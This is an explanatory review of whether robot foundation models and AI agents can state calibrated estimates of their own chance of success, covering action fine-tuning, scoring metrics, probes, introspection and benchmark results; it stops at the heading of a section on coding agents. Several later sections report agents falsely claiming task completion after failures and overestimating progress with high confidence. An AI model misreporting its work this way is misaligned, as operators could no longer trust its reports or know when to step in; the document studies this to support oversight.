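# Can robot foundation models state their own chance of success after action fine-tuning?

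## How a language model becomes a robot policy, and how success predictions are scored

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and that engineers can adapt to many tasks and machines. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text. They train the VLM further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. This further training is called action fine-tuning, and the VLM inside a VLA is called its backbone.

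Before action fine-tuning, the backbone can answer questions about images. Given a photograph of a crowded table and asked how likely a gripper is to lift the mug, it would produce an answer, as a percentage if asked for one. After fine-tuning, it is part of a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what the robot does next, and it issues motor commands several times a second. Whether it can still state its chance of success, and whether that number is useful, depends first on how fine-tuning changes its output.

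### Actions written as text

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes most recent VLMs as having three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words, and the language model processes the image and text together. The language model represents text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Its output layer, the language head, assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. To generate text, including a stated probability such as "70%", the software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

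The first VLAs left that machinery unchanged and wrote the robot's actions as text. In *RT-2*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the term VLA, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) described each movement by three displacements of the robot's hand, three rotations and the opening of the gripper. They divided the range of each quantity into 256 bins and wrote down the bin numbers, along with a number for a command that ends the episode (one attempt at a task). A training example then looked like an ordinary question and answer, where the question was what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction and the answer was a string of integers beginning, say, "1 128 91 241". One of their two VLMs already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000. In the other, they overwrote the 256 least used tokens to represent actions.

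Three details of RT-2 matter for self-prediction. The software restricted the model to valid action tokens on robot prompts but left the whole vocabulary available for ordinary questions about images. Brohan and colleagues also kept web images and text in the training mix, so the model continued to train on answers in words. Finally, the policy is meant to trigger an end-of-episode command when it has completed the task. This command is a one-bit success report inside the action string, but it carries no probability and comes only at the end.

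OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, follows the same recipe with less protection for language. Its language model had only 100 spare token slots, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens here too. They trained on 970,000 robot episodes and computed the loss only on the action tokens, so training did not reward sensible sentences. They also made 27 passes through the data, compared with one or two for a typical language model, because performance on the real robot kept improving. Under these conditions, one would expect catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new.

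OpenVLA emits seven tokens for every control step, which is slow for fast movements. A later scheme, FAST, compresses a whole stretch of movement at once. According to *SCALE* (2026), FAST rewrites the movement as a sum of frequencies, merges common runs of symbols, and produces a variable-length string from a vocabulary of 2,048 action tokens. Each token still has a probability, and some researchers use those probabilities as a confidence signal.

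### Actions from a separate network

Robot models increasingly generate continuous movements directly instead of using tokens to drive the motors, a shift described in the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The main example here is Physical Intelligence's π models, from π0 in October 2024 to π0.7 in April 2026.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took a VLM of 3 billion parameters and attached an action expert, a second network of 300 million parameters that reads the backbone's internal activations and produces the next 50 actions as one chunk. It does so by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a movement in small steps. During training the developers take a demonstrated chunk A, draw random noise ε, and blend the two:

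A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The network sees the blend and the robot's observation o, and learns the velocity v that carries noise towards the demonstrated movement. On the robot the process starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and repeats the update

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

until τ reaches 1. Black and colleagues used ten steps of δ = 0.1 and could control robots at up to 50 commands a second. No word or action token appears anywhere on this path. The language head has no part in producing the movement, and the action expert supplies no ready-made probability for the chunk it generates.

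The newer *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses both designs, combining a 4-billion-parameter backbone with an 860-million-parameter action expert. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens and the expert learns to produce continuous movements, but the expert's training signal does not flow back into the backbone. The training data also include visual question answering and plain text. A 2026 model's backbone may therefore have had much more language training than OpenVLA's, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

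π0.7 even receives text about how well an episode went. Human annotators score the quality of training episodes from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain a mistake, and those labels go into the prompt. When the robot runs, the software always fills in quality 5 and no mistake. But this is an instruction about how to move. A prompt that reads "Quality: 5" is no evidence that the model expects to do well, and π0.7 would receive the same prompt before an attempt that was bound to fail.

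### Why ask, and when

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers, who upload their own recordings, fine-tune a π model and run it on their own robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions problems its partners met, such as a garment turned inside out, an ingredient that would not stay in the scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. One partner runs a wheel loader with nobody in the cab. The person responsible for such a machine has to decide which jobs to give it and when to step in, and a good estimate of its chance of success would help with both decisions.

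There is some experimental evidence that it helps when a robot reports its confidence. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, switching between manual and automatic control as they liked. Before some of the tasks, the screen showed the robot's confidence on a five-grade scale from "very bad" to "very good". Teams that got an accurate report failed significantly less often than teams that got none, with a moderate effect size, and they also aborted more missions. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed. However, the grade came from 100 simulated runs of the robot's own policy on the same map it was about to cross. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such simulation, so the experiment supports the value of a good estimate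 but doesn't test whether a VLA can supply one.

The moment of asking changes the question. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, separate three:

- Before the attempt, the operator wants to know whether to assign the task at all. The answer is a pure forecast.
- During the attempt, the operator wants to know how the work is going and whether to intervene. The answer mixes a judgement of the present scene with a forecast of the rest.
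- After the attempt, the question is what happened and what to change. Often a careful look at the final scene settles it.

Frasca and colleagues could answer all three questions on a small humanoid robot because its software kept an explicit success probability for each action. For a new sequence, the software multiplied the probabilities of the steps, and it assumed 0.5 for any basic action it had never tried. A VLA stores no such probabilities, so anything it has learned about its own reliability would be in its weights. Recognising a dropped mug in the last camera image shows that a model can see the failure, but not that it could have predicted it.

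Papers differ in what they mean by "confidence". In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that collects reports at all three moments of the same attempt, it means the model's stated probability that its own judgement is correct, so a model can forecast failure with high confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) uses the word for the probability that the task will succeed, and mostly takes the value from just before the first action.

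### Scoring the forecasts

Write cᵢ for the forecast probability of success in episode i, and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, over N episodes. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies:

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c.

Of all the episodes that got an 80% forecast, 80% should succeed. Real data never supply enough episodes at each exact value, so researchers sort the forecasts into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

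ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |acc(k) − conf(k)|,

where nₖ is the number of episodes in bin k, acc(k) their success rate and conf(k) their mean forecast. Zero is perfect. The choice of bins affects the result: Yang and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Zollo and Zemel use bins with equal numbers of episodes, and small differences between their ECE figures mean little.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared error:

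Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability, and the score also improves when forecasts correctly differ from the average success rate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. Take every possible pair of one success and one failure. With n₁ successes and n₀ failures,

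AUROC = (pairs in which the success got the higher forecast + ½ · tied pairs) / (n₁ · n₀).

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random numbers would score on average.

Suppose a robot predicts a 90% chance of success before each of ten episodes and succeeds in six. All the forecasts fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. If the robot had predicted 60% every time, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score would be (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. That would be a large improvement for an operator planning a day's output, but neither set of forecasts helps an operator choose which of the ten episodes to watch. The forecasts are tied in all 24 pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

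Two more robots have the same six successes in ten episodes. The first predicts an 80% chance of success before five episodes, four of which succeed, and a 40% chance before the other five, two of which succeed. The second halves these predictions to 40% and 20%, which leaves the ranking of the episodes unchanged.

| Forecast before each episode | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
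| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 40% or 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The robot in the last row has the same calibration error as the one that always predicts 90%, but it is far more useful. Anyone with a record of its past episodes can see that its predictions should be doubled. A formula applied to a constant gives another constant, so no such correction can make the robot that always predicts 90% distinguish likely successes from likely failures. Poor calibration can often be repaired easily afterwards, unlike poor discrimination.

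A Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. A constant forecast equal to the success rate p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% success but only 0.0475 at 95%. A low score from a robot that nearly always succeeds may therefore reflect the robot's skill rather than the quality of its forecasts. AUROC can mislead when the episodes mix easy and hard tasks, because a model can score well by recognising the hard tasks even if it cannot predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

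Ten episodes is also a very small sample. A robot whose true success rate is 60% gets exactly six successes in only about a quarter of such runs, so a correct 60% forecast will usually show some calibration error by chance. Six successes are stronger evidence against the 90% forecast, since a robot with a true success rate of 90% would get six or fewer only about 1.3% of the time.

Data from Yang and colleagues contain a real example of the constant forecaster. They asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, an unmodified general model controlling a simulated household agent, whether its latest action had advanced the task, set it back or changed nothing. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. After they applied a simple correction fitted on other tasks, all the confidences fell in a single bin, close to the model's average accuracy, and the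 calibration error dropped to 0.03%.

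## What counts as a prediction of one's own success

The Brier score and AUROC can be computed for any number attached to an episode. But a number counts as a robot's prediction of its own success only if it estimates the probability that the robot will succeed in that episode, and several of the numbers that researchers call confidence estimate something else.

### The target belongs to the policy

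Write π for the policy, s for the state of the robot and its surroundings when someone asks, and ℓ for the instruction. The target is

q(π, s, ℓ) = P(Y = 1 | policy π acts from state s on instruction ℓ),

where Y is 1 if the robot completes the task within a set time limit and 0 otherwise. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for VLAs, uses essentially this definition and computes the probability over the trajectories that the policy itself produces.

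q can lie between 0 and 1 even for a fixed policy in a fixed scene. A policy like π0 starts each chunk of movement from fresh random noise, so two attempts from the same starting position can end differently. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) measured how often this happens with a policy that predicts both its actions and how the scene will change. In each of 24 simulated tasks, the policy attempted 30 fixed scenes 16 times each, with only the random seed changing. The first attempt succeeded in 64.3% of the scenes, and at least one of the 16 attempts succeeded in 77.4%. So in 13.1% of the scenes, the policy failed on the first attempt but succeeded on a later one from the same start.

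The value of q depends on the policy as well as the scene. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) compared checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training. They ran each checkpoint 32 times from each of the same 500 starting conditions in a simulated threading task. Early in training, the policy improved from almost every starting condition. Later, the share of starting conditions with many successes kept growing, but so did the share with none. The average success rate can therefore hold steady or rise while the chance of success in some scenes falls to nearly zero. These policies were small and had no language backbone, but Sun and colleagues saw the same conflict between average success and the number of scenes the policy could solve at all when they trained π0.5, a VLA, on 65 simulated tasks.

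### Five signals

Papers use five kinds of numbers as estimates of success, which differ in where they come from and what they were trained to match.

| Signal | How to get it | What training fitted it to | Available from π0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Ask in words and read the number in the reply | Usually human text | Only if the backbone still answers questions |
| Answer-token probability | Ask whether the robot will succeed and read the probability of "Yes" | Usually human text | Only if the backbone still answers questions |
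| Action-token probability | Read the probabilities of the chosen action tokens | The next action in the demonstrations | No |
| Probe output | Fit a small predictor to frozen activations | Usually episode outcomes | Yes |
| Trained value estimate | Train a network, or an extra output of the model, to predict success | Episode outcomes | Yes |

Stated and answer-token probabilities both come through the language head, but they can disagree and fail in different ways. A stated probability exists only if the model writes a readable number. In a five-question pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the best prompt got a usable answer to every question from one small VLM and to only one question from another. The probability of "Yes" can always be computed, even for a VLA that can no longer interpret the question.

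The use of answer tokens in language models goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They had a model answer a question, showed it the answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gave to option (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With examples, the largest model (52 billion parameters) could tell its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. P(True) rates an answer already given, so its nearest equivalent for a robot is a check on a finished attempt.

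Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", is closer to a forecast because it estimates, before the model answers a question, the probability that the answer will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction of correct ones as the true value, which is the same construction as q with a question in place of a scene. They first tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage. This produced no major gains in early experiments, so they added a separate numerical output and trained it together with the rest of the model. The main P(IK) results come from this output and don't show that the model could put the number into words.

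"Value" is the term from reinforcement learning. If the only reward is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the value of a state is the current policy's probability of succeeding from there (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, 2026). A probe trained on outcomes can estimate the same probability. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates it less directly. It uses the activations of a frozen VLA to score how closely an attempt resembles successful demonstrations, then converts the scores into success probabilities in a later calibration step. Training a value output, as with P(IK), can change the model, but fitting a probe does not.

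### What action-token probability measures

Zollo and Zemel turned to action tokens because they did not expect current VLAs to answer questions about their own confidence. For OpenVLA, which selects the most probable token for each of seven action dimensions, their baseline is the mean of the seven winning probabilities:

c = (1/7) · Σ_d max_k p_d(k),

where p_d(k) is the probability of token k in dimension d. If the six movement tokens each had a probability of 0.6 and the gripper token had 1.0, c would be 0.66.

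That number describes how strongly the policy favours one next movement over the alternatives. Fine-tuning fitted it to what the demonstrators did next, not to whether the episodes succeeded. There is still reason to expect some connection with success, because a policy tends both to favour one action strongly and to succeed in familiar situations, while an unusual scene can spread the probabilities and lead to failure. Zollo and Zemel treat this as a hypothesis to test, which seems right, because a policy can also favour one action strongly and fail, or spread its probabilities and succeed.

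*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where action probability understates the chance of success. Suppose a task has two steps, and the first action secures success while the second makes no difference. If the demonstrators chose the second action at random, a perfectly trained policy gives it a probability of 0.5 but succeeds every time. An example could be a gripper that opens and closes on the way to an object. Action probability can also be too high after an irreversible failure. Once a bottle has rolled out of reach, the chance of success, q, is zero, but the policy may still give a high probability to its next movement. In Zollo and Zemel's simulations, calibration improved until about halfway through the episode, then levelled off or got worse.

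Their results before the first action vary widely across 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 episodes in each. OpenVLA succeeded 88% of the time with an ECE of 0.06 on a suite of object-moving tasks, but 53.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.38 on a suite of longer tasks. Its Brier score on the longer tasks was 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 53.2%. UniVLA, another VLA, succeeded 97.2% of the time on a third suite with an ECE of 0.16. At that success rate, most of the calibration error must come from probabilities that were too low.

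Ranking successes above failures is a separate problem. On the same suite of longer tasks, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that OpenVLA's average action-token probability had an AUROC of 0.48 on held-out tasks, which is about chance. They then trained a small network on episode outcomes, with the sequence of action-token probabilities as its input, and it reached 0.73. The probabilities therefore contain usable information, but extracting it required outcome data. The network's output is a trained value estimate, even though its input is action-token probability.

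### Four conditions for a useful self-report

For a robot model's report in words to be useful, four things have to be true:

1. The model encodes information about the outcome.
2. The information concerns its own policy.
3. The information reaches the words.
4. The number is calibrated.

There is some evidence that an action-tuned policy contains information about whether it will succeed. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used OpenVLA's activations to predict failures before the robot reached an unrecoverable state. Scenes that could end in either success or failure are harder to assess. If the chance of success, q, is 0.5, a perfect forecaster predicts 50% every time, so a low AUROC on such scenes doesn't show that the model lacks information. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to repeat the attempt from the same start and compare the forecast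 with the success rate, which is easy in a simulator but laborious in a real kitchen.

It is harder to show that the information concerns the model's own policy, because an outside observer can also see most of what makes a task difficult. The best evidence comes from language models answering questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which questions a model would get right. Probes on the model's own activations did little or no better than probes on another model's activations. But the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, which would hide any private knowledge. On only the questions where the two models differed, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

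Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small effect with two models of the same design, A and B, trained on different text. On questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B got right, A's was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. Both models' scores mostly reflected general difficulty, with a small part specific to each model. That part might be larger for a robot policy, since a photograph doesn't show which demonstrations the policy was trained on, but this is a guess.

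A model can also contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter language model predicted both its actual accuracy and the confidence it would state. The model represented the two largely separately, along orthogonal directions in its activations. Training may teach a model to express this kind of information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training language models to write out a probe's calibrated output, after which the probe is no longer needed.

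The language model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) was poorly calibrated. It was right 70% of the time when it stated 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A correction fitted to past answers would fix much of this if the new questions resembled the old ones. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on story completion, it gave uniformly low values and had a Brier score of 0.43. Training on more kinds of task, including story completion, lowered the Brier score to 0.11. Further training of a robot's policy changes q, so it can undo a correction just as a change of task can.

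### One backbone, two checkpoints

A forecast can be well calibrated without being about the policy. Suppose engineers fine-tune one backbone and save two checkpoints. From the same starting scenes, the early checkpoint succeeds 40% of the time and the late one 90%. Someone shows the original backbone a starting image and asks how likely the robot is to succeed.

The backbone has to give the same answer for both policies, because its weights, the image and the question are the same each time. If the software samples replies at random, they may vary, but they come from the same distribution for both policies.

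Say the backbone always answers 65%, and each policy runs 100 episodes. There are 40 + 90 = 130 successes in 200 episodes, or 65%, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the pooled data. For the early checkpoint they are 25 points too high, and for the late one 25 points too low. Compare a forecaster that says 40% or 90% depending on which policy is running:

| Forecast | Pooled ECE | Pooled Brier score | Pooled AUROC | Error for each policy |
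|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 | 25 points |
| 40% or 90%, by policy | 0 | 0.165 | 0.77 | 0 |

The ECE is the same for both forecasts. The constant forecast's ECE would also stop being zero if the mix of episodes changed. For example, with three early-checkpoint episodes for every late one, the pooled success rate would be 52.5%. The other forecast's AUROC of 0.77 comes entirely from knowing which policy is running, because that forecast never changes within either policy's 100 episodes.

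An engineer could get around this by adding a line to the prompt, such as "this policy succeeded in 40 of its last 100 attempts". The backbone could then give a sensible answer, but so could anyone else who read the line. The fine-tuned checkpoints, by contrast, have different weights, so they could in principle give different answers to the same question about the same image. Experiments would be needed to find out whether those answers track each checkpoint's own success rate.

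### Does self-report need privileged access?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. For example, you know you are hungry without watching yourself eat. One might require something similar of a robot model before calling its forecast a self-report.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) calls a model f-introspective if it can compute f(π(a|s), s) directly and with high accuracy, where f is some property of the policy's behaviour and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. "Directly" means without writing out any reasoning, so the model can't act out its behaviour first and report the result. A long-term version of the definition covers properties that emerge only over many steps. For a robot, f would be q, its chance of success. This would be demanding to predict because success depends on friction, weight and obstacles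 as well as the robot's own actions. The language models in the paper only had to predict their own text, such as the fifth word of a reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma.

Naphade and colleagues compare models with outside predictors only when they test for introspection. Their language models predicted their own behaviour better than the average of the other models. This is a lenient standard, because anyone who wanted a forecast would use the best outside predictor. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a self-report should be more accurate than a prediction from another model given the same outside information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that shows why. Some language models seem able to report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. But a model asked to write a "crazy"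 sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting, and a different model can make the same guess from the sentence. Similarly, a VLA that forecasts failure whenever it sees a cluttered table may be making a guess that another model could make from the same image.

Evidence is divided on whether language models pass the stricter test. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does. Past results mattered more, and a predictor trained on the records of eight models beat predictors trained on each model's record alone. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that an observer fine-tuned from an assistant model answered questions about the assistant's behaviour better than outside models trained on the same data. Starting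 from the assistant's weights evidently helped, though the observer may simply have learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

For an operator deciding whether to start a wheel loader, an accurate forecast is just as useful from a spectator with good records as from a model with privileged access to itself. Spectators can be accurate. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a separate video-predicting model received the first image and the recorded actions of six robot policies, each in the same 90 sessions. GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos, and the estimated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.98. But this spectator needed the policy's actions for the whole session, and the result concerns average success rates, not individual attempts. Private knowledge would be most valuable for a new checkpoint with no track record, because an outsider would have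 little evidence except the scene.

Researchers could use the two checkpoints to test for it in a VLA. They would ask both checkpoints about the same starting images, run both policies many times from each start, and score each checkpoint's answers against both sets of results, much as Kadavath and colleagues did with their models A and B. If the early checkpoint's answers fit the late checkpoint's results as well as they fit its own, those answers are forecasts about the scene.

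## Stated success estimates from general models that control a robot or agent

A general model with no action fine-tuning can still control a robot by calling tools, such as a command to pick up a cup. A model used this way is called an agent. It uses the same weights to choose its next command and to answer questions about how the task will go, so an operator can ask the policy itself in plain words. Unlike a VLA, an agent doesn't produce fine movements many times a second. But if its forecasts are poor, action fine-tuning can't be the cause.

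### Household tasks with things going wrong

Yang and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind. Eight current models attempted the same 100 tasks in simulated homes, ranging from simple bodily actions to sequences such as washing one's face and then eating bread. On each turn, the model received one first-person image and a text record of its position, its posture and every visible object. It chose one of 42 actions, such as walking to an object, opening a door or taking something in its hand, and the simulator carried out the movement. These models had an easier job than a VLA, which usually gets no such list of objects and has to produce the movement itself.

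The simulator also introduced 17 kinds of disturbance, such as dropping a held object, stopping a walk halfway, or making a door unresponsive. The model got no error message when this happened, so it had to notice the problem in its next observation. Attempts contained 0.92 disturbances on average, and about half had none.

Before each attempt, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would satisfy and gave its confidence that the forecast was exactly right. On every turn, it listed what it had achieved so far, judged the effect of its last action and updated the forecast. Afterwards, it reviewed the whole attempt. When the model forecast that it would satisfy every requirement, its confidence was a stated probability of success.

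The models generally expected near-complete success before they started, but each completed only 33 to 59 of the 100 tasks. Their forecasts became more accurate during the attempt, and for all eight models the final review was more accurate than the first forecast. Even the final review, made after the attempt had ended, overestimated how much the model had completed.

Judgements of current progress got worse over the same period. Late in the attempt, the models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that early judgements are easier because the right answer is usually that nothing is finished yet. Later, the model has to check which actions worked and whether earlier achievements still hold. Seven models lowered their confidence as the judgements got harder, but by less than their accuracy fell. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence stayed at 96%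 to 97% throughout.

Many of the errors were reports of progress when nothing had changed. One model was supposed to eat bread but picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another attempt, a disturbance knocked the bread out of the robot's hand. The model treated the empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor.

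These mistakes carried over into the forecasts, so an operator can't always take a rising estimate as a sign of real progress. The models changed their forecast between consecutive reports only 12.5% of the time. These changes raised accuracy by an average of 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. But when a change coincided with a false report of progress, predicted completion rose by 30.6 points and accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Even when the forecast stayed the same, the model's confidence in it rose after false progress, though by less than after real progress.

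### What a correction can repair

Yang and colleagues then corrected the confidences with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

q̃ = σ(a · logit(q) + b), with a ≥ 0.

Here q is the stated confidence, logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)), and σ is the inverse of the logit, which turns the result back into a probability. With a = 1 and b = −2, for example, a stated 95% becomes 72% and a stated 80% becomes 35%. They fitted a and b separately for each model and type of report, using different tasks from the ones they scored.

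| Model | ECE before the attempt | Same, corrected | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
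| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The correction removed most of the calibration error in the first forecasts. The remaining error may be mostly chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of several points with only 100 forecasts per model. But the fit used the same mix of tasks and disturbances as the test, and an operator would need a similar record of past attempts to apply the correction.

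The AUROC columns show how well the raw confidences separated right judgements from wrong ones. Values of 0.72 to 0.87 before the first action are good, and much better than the optimistic forecasts would suggest.

Some of this is probably just recognition of hard tasks, since the 100 tasks ranged from simple actions, which allowed the model two or three turns, to composite tasks, which allowed up to 15.

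Comparing reports within a single attempt removes differences between tasks, and the AUROC for judgements of current progress was still 0.56 for Gemini and 0.70 to 0.95 for the others. Time may confound this comparison, since confidence and accuracy both tended to fall as the attempt went on. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows that such effects can be strong in text-based tasks. A score based only on the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, while the stated confidence of an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent was near chance.

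### Claims of success after a failure

In several other experiments, the agent ends the attempt by declaring the task done or giving up, rather than stating a probability, and the researchers check whether it was right. Many of these agents command the position of a robot's gripper directly, so their level of control is closer to that of a VLA.

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. For example, a key turns only anticlockwise, or a card weighted at one end tips off the shelf. The agent got no verdict until it ended the attempt and stated whether it had finished the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50% of first attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 47.5%. Astra made and repaired an error in 87% of its successful first attempts, so it can often recognise that something has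 gone wrong.

It did much worse when the failure was hard to see. In one task, a nearly invisible lid covers a box, so cubes dropped from above land on the lid. In another, clear end caps make a phone too long for a box it seems to fit. On these two tasks, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Opus, for example, detected that the gripper had stopped too early above the covered box, concluded that the cube had reached the bottom, and released it. Agents looked at the scene again after the final release in only 14% of cases.

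When Xie and colleagues told Opus to verify every condition of the goal, its success rate rose only from 0% to 13%. When they told it the hidden cause, the rate was 88%. Looking again doesn't help much with an obstacle such as a transparent lid unless the agent suspects that it is there.

Results were better across all 40 tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of false completion claims was 22%. The rate fell to 14% when the prompt told the agent to test physical assumptions with small movements and recheck finished steps.

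The rate of false success claims varies widely between experiments, even for the same model. In *RUIBench* by Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), GPT-6 Astra ended 70.9% of its failed episodes by claiming to have completed the task, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 82.1%. In *ICLWorld* (2026), Astra claimed completion in only 24% of failed robot runs and gave up in the other 76%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control the robot by writing programs, Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of failed attempts. Models could give up in both *RUIBench* and *ICLWorld*, so that option alone can't explain the difference between them. The tasks may matter more. In one *ICLWorld* run, for example, a block visibly failed to settle into its cell, and Astra reported that it could not correct the position.

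*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, the share of all attempted subtasks, including successful ones, on which the model made a false claim. This share was 24% for Astra and 39% for Claude Opus 5.

An agent may declare success without judging that it has succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents that reported success after making no progress. They may have misread the scene or used the report to end the episode, and their behaviour doesn't show which. InternVL3.5-38B, an open VLM, made the opposite error in the same experiments. It reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to wander. A stated probability is easier to interpret because it doesn't also end the attempt.

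### The wording of the question

If agents are too optimistic, asking them differently might produce more accurate estimates. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of asking in the video game Minecraft, using 30 tasks across three levels of difficulty. They asked the agent how confident it was in what it saw and in its plan, then averaged its answers over the steps of five attempts. The score isn't a pure forecast because it includes information from during the attempts.

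With a plain question, OpenAI's GPT-4V had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. When the prompt told it to reason step by step first, these improved to 0.16 and 0.83. Asking for a plan first worked about as well, and asking for several plans with a probability for each helped less. The gain is large, though it was measured on only 30 tasks and GPT-4V is now an old model.

Yu and colleagues also tested two language models that other researchers had fine-tuned for Minecraft. With the plain question, MineLLM had an AUROC of 0.53 and STEVE 0.58. Step-by-step reasoning raised these to 0.64 and 0.72, still well below GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had damaged the models' language and with it their ability to express uncertainty. If they are right, action fine-tuning might do the same to a VLA. However, both models started from weaker language models than GPT-4V, and Yu and colleagues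 didn't compare either one with its version before fine-tuning.

Models can also be asked to rate something other than their confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 language models rate themselves in several ways on 38 text tasks. The models' ratings of the effort required predicted failure best on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while their ratings of confidence and ability worked best on tasks that mainly involved recalling facts. A different rating might work best for robot tasks.

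### Coding agents are overconfident too

If robot agents are optimistic mainly because they have poor vision or an unfamiliar body, coding agents should be more realistic, since they don't have to judge things like whether a cube is inside a box.

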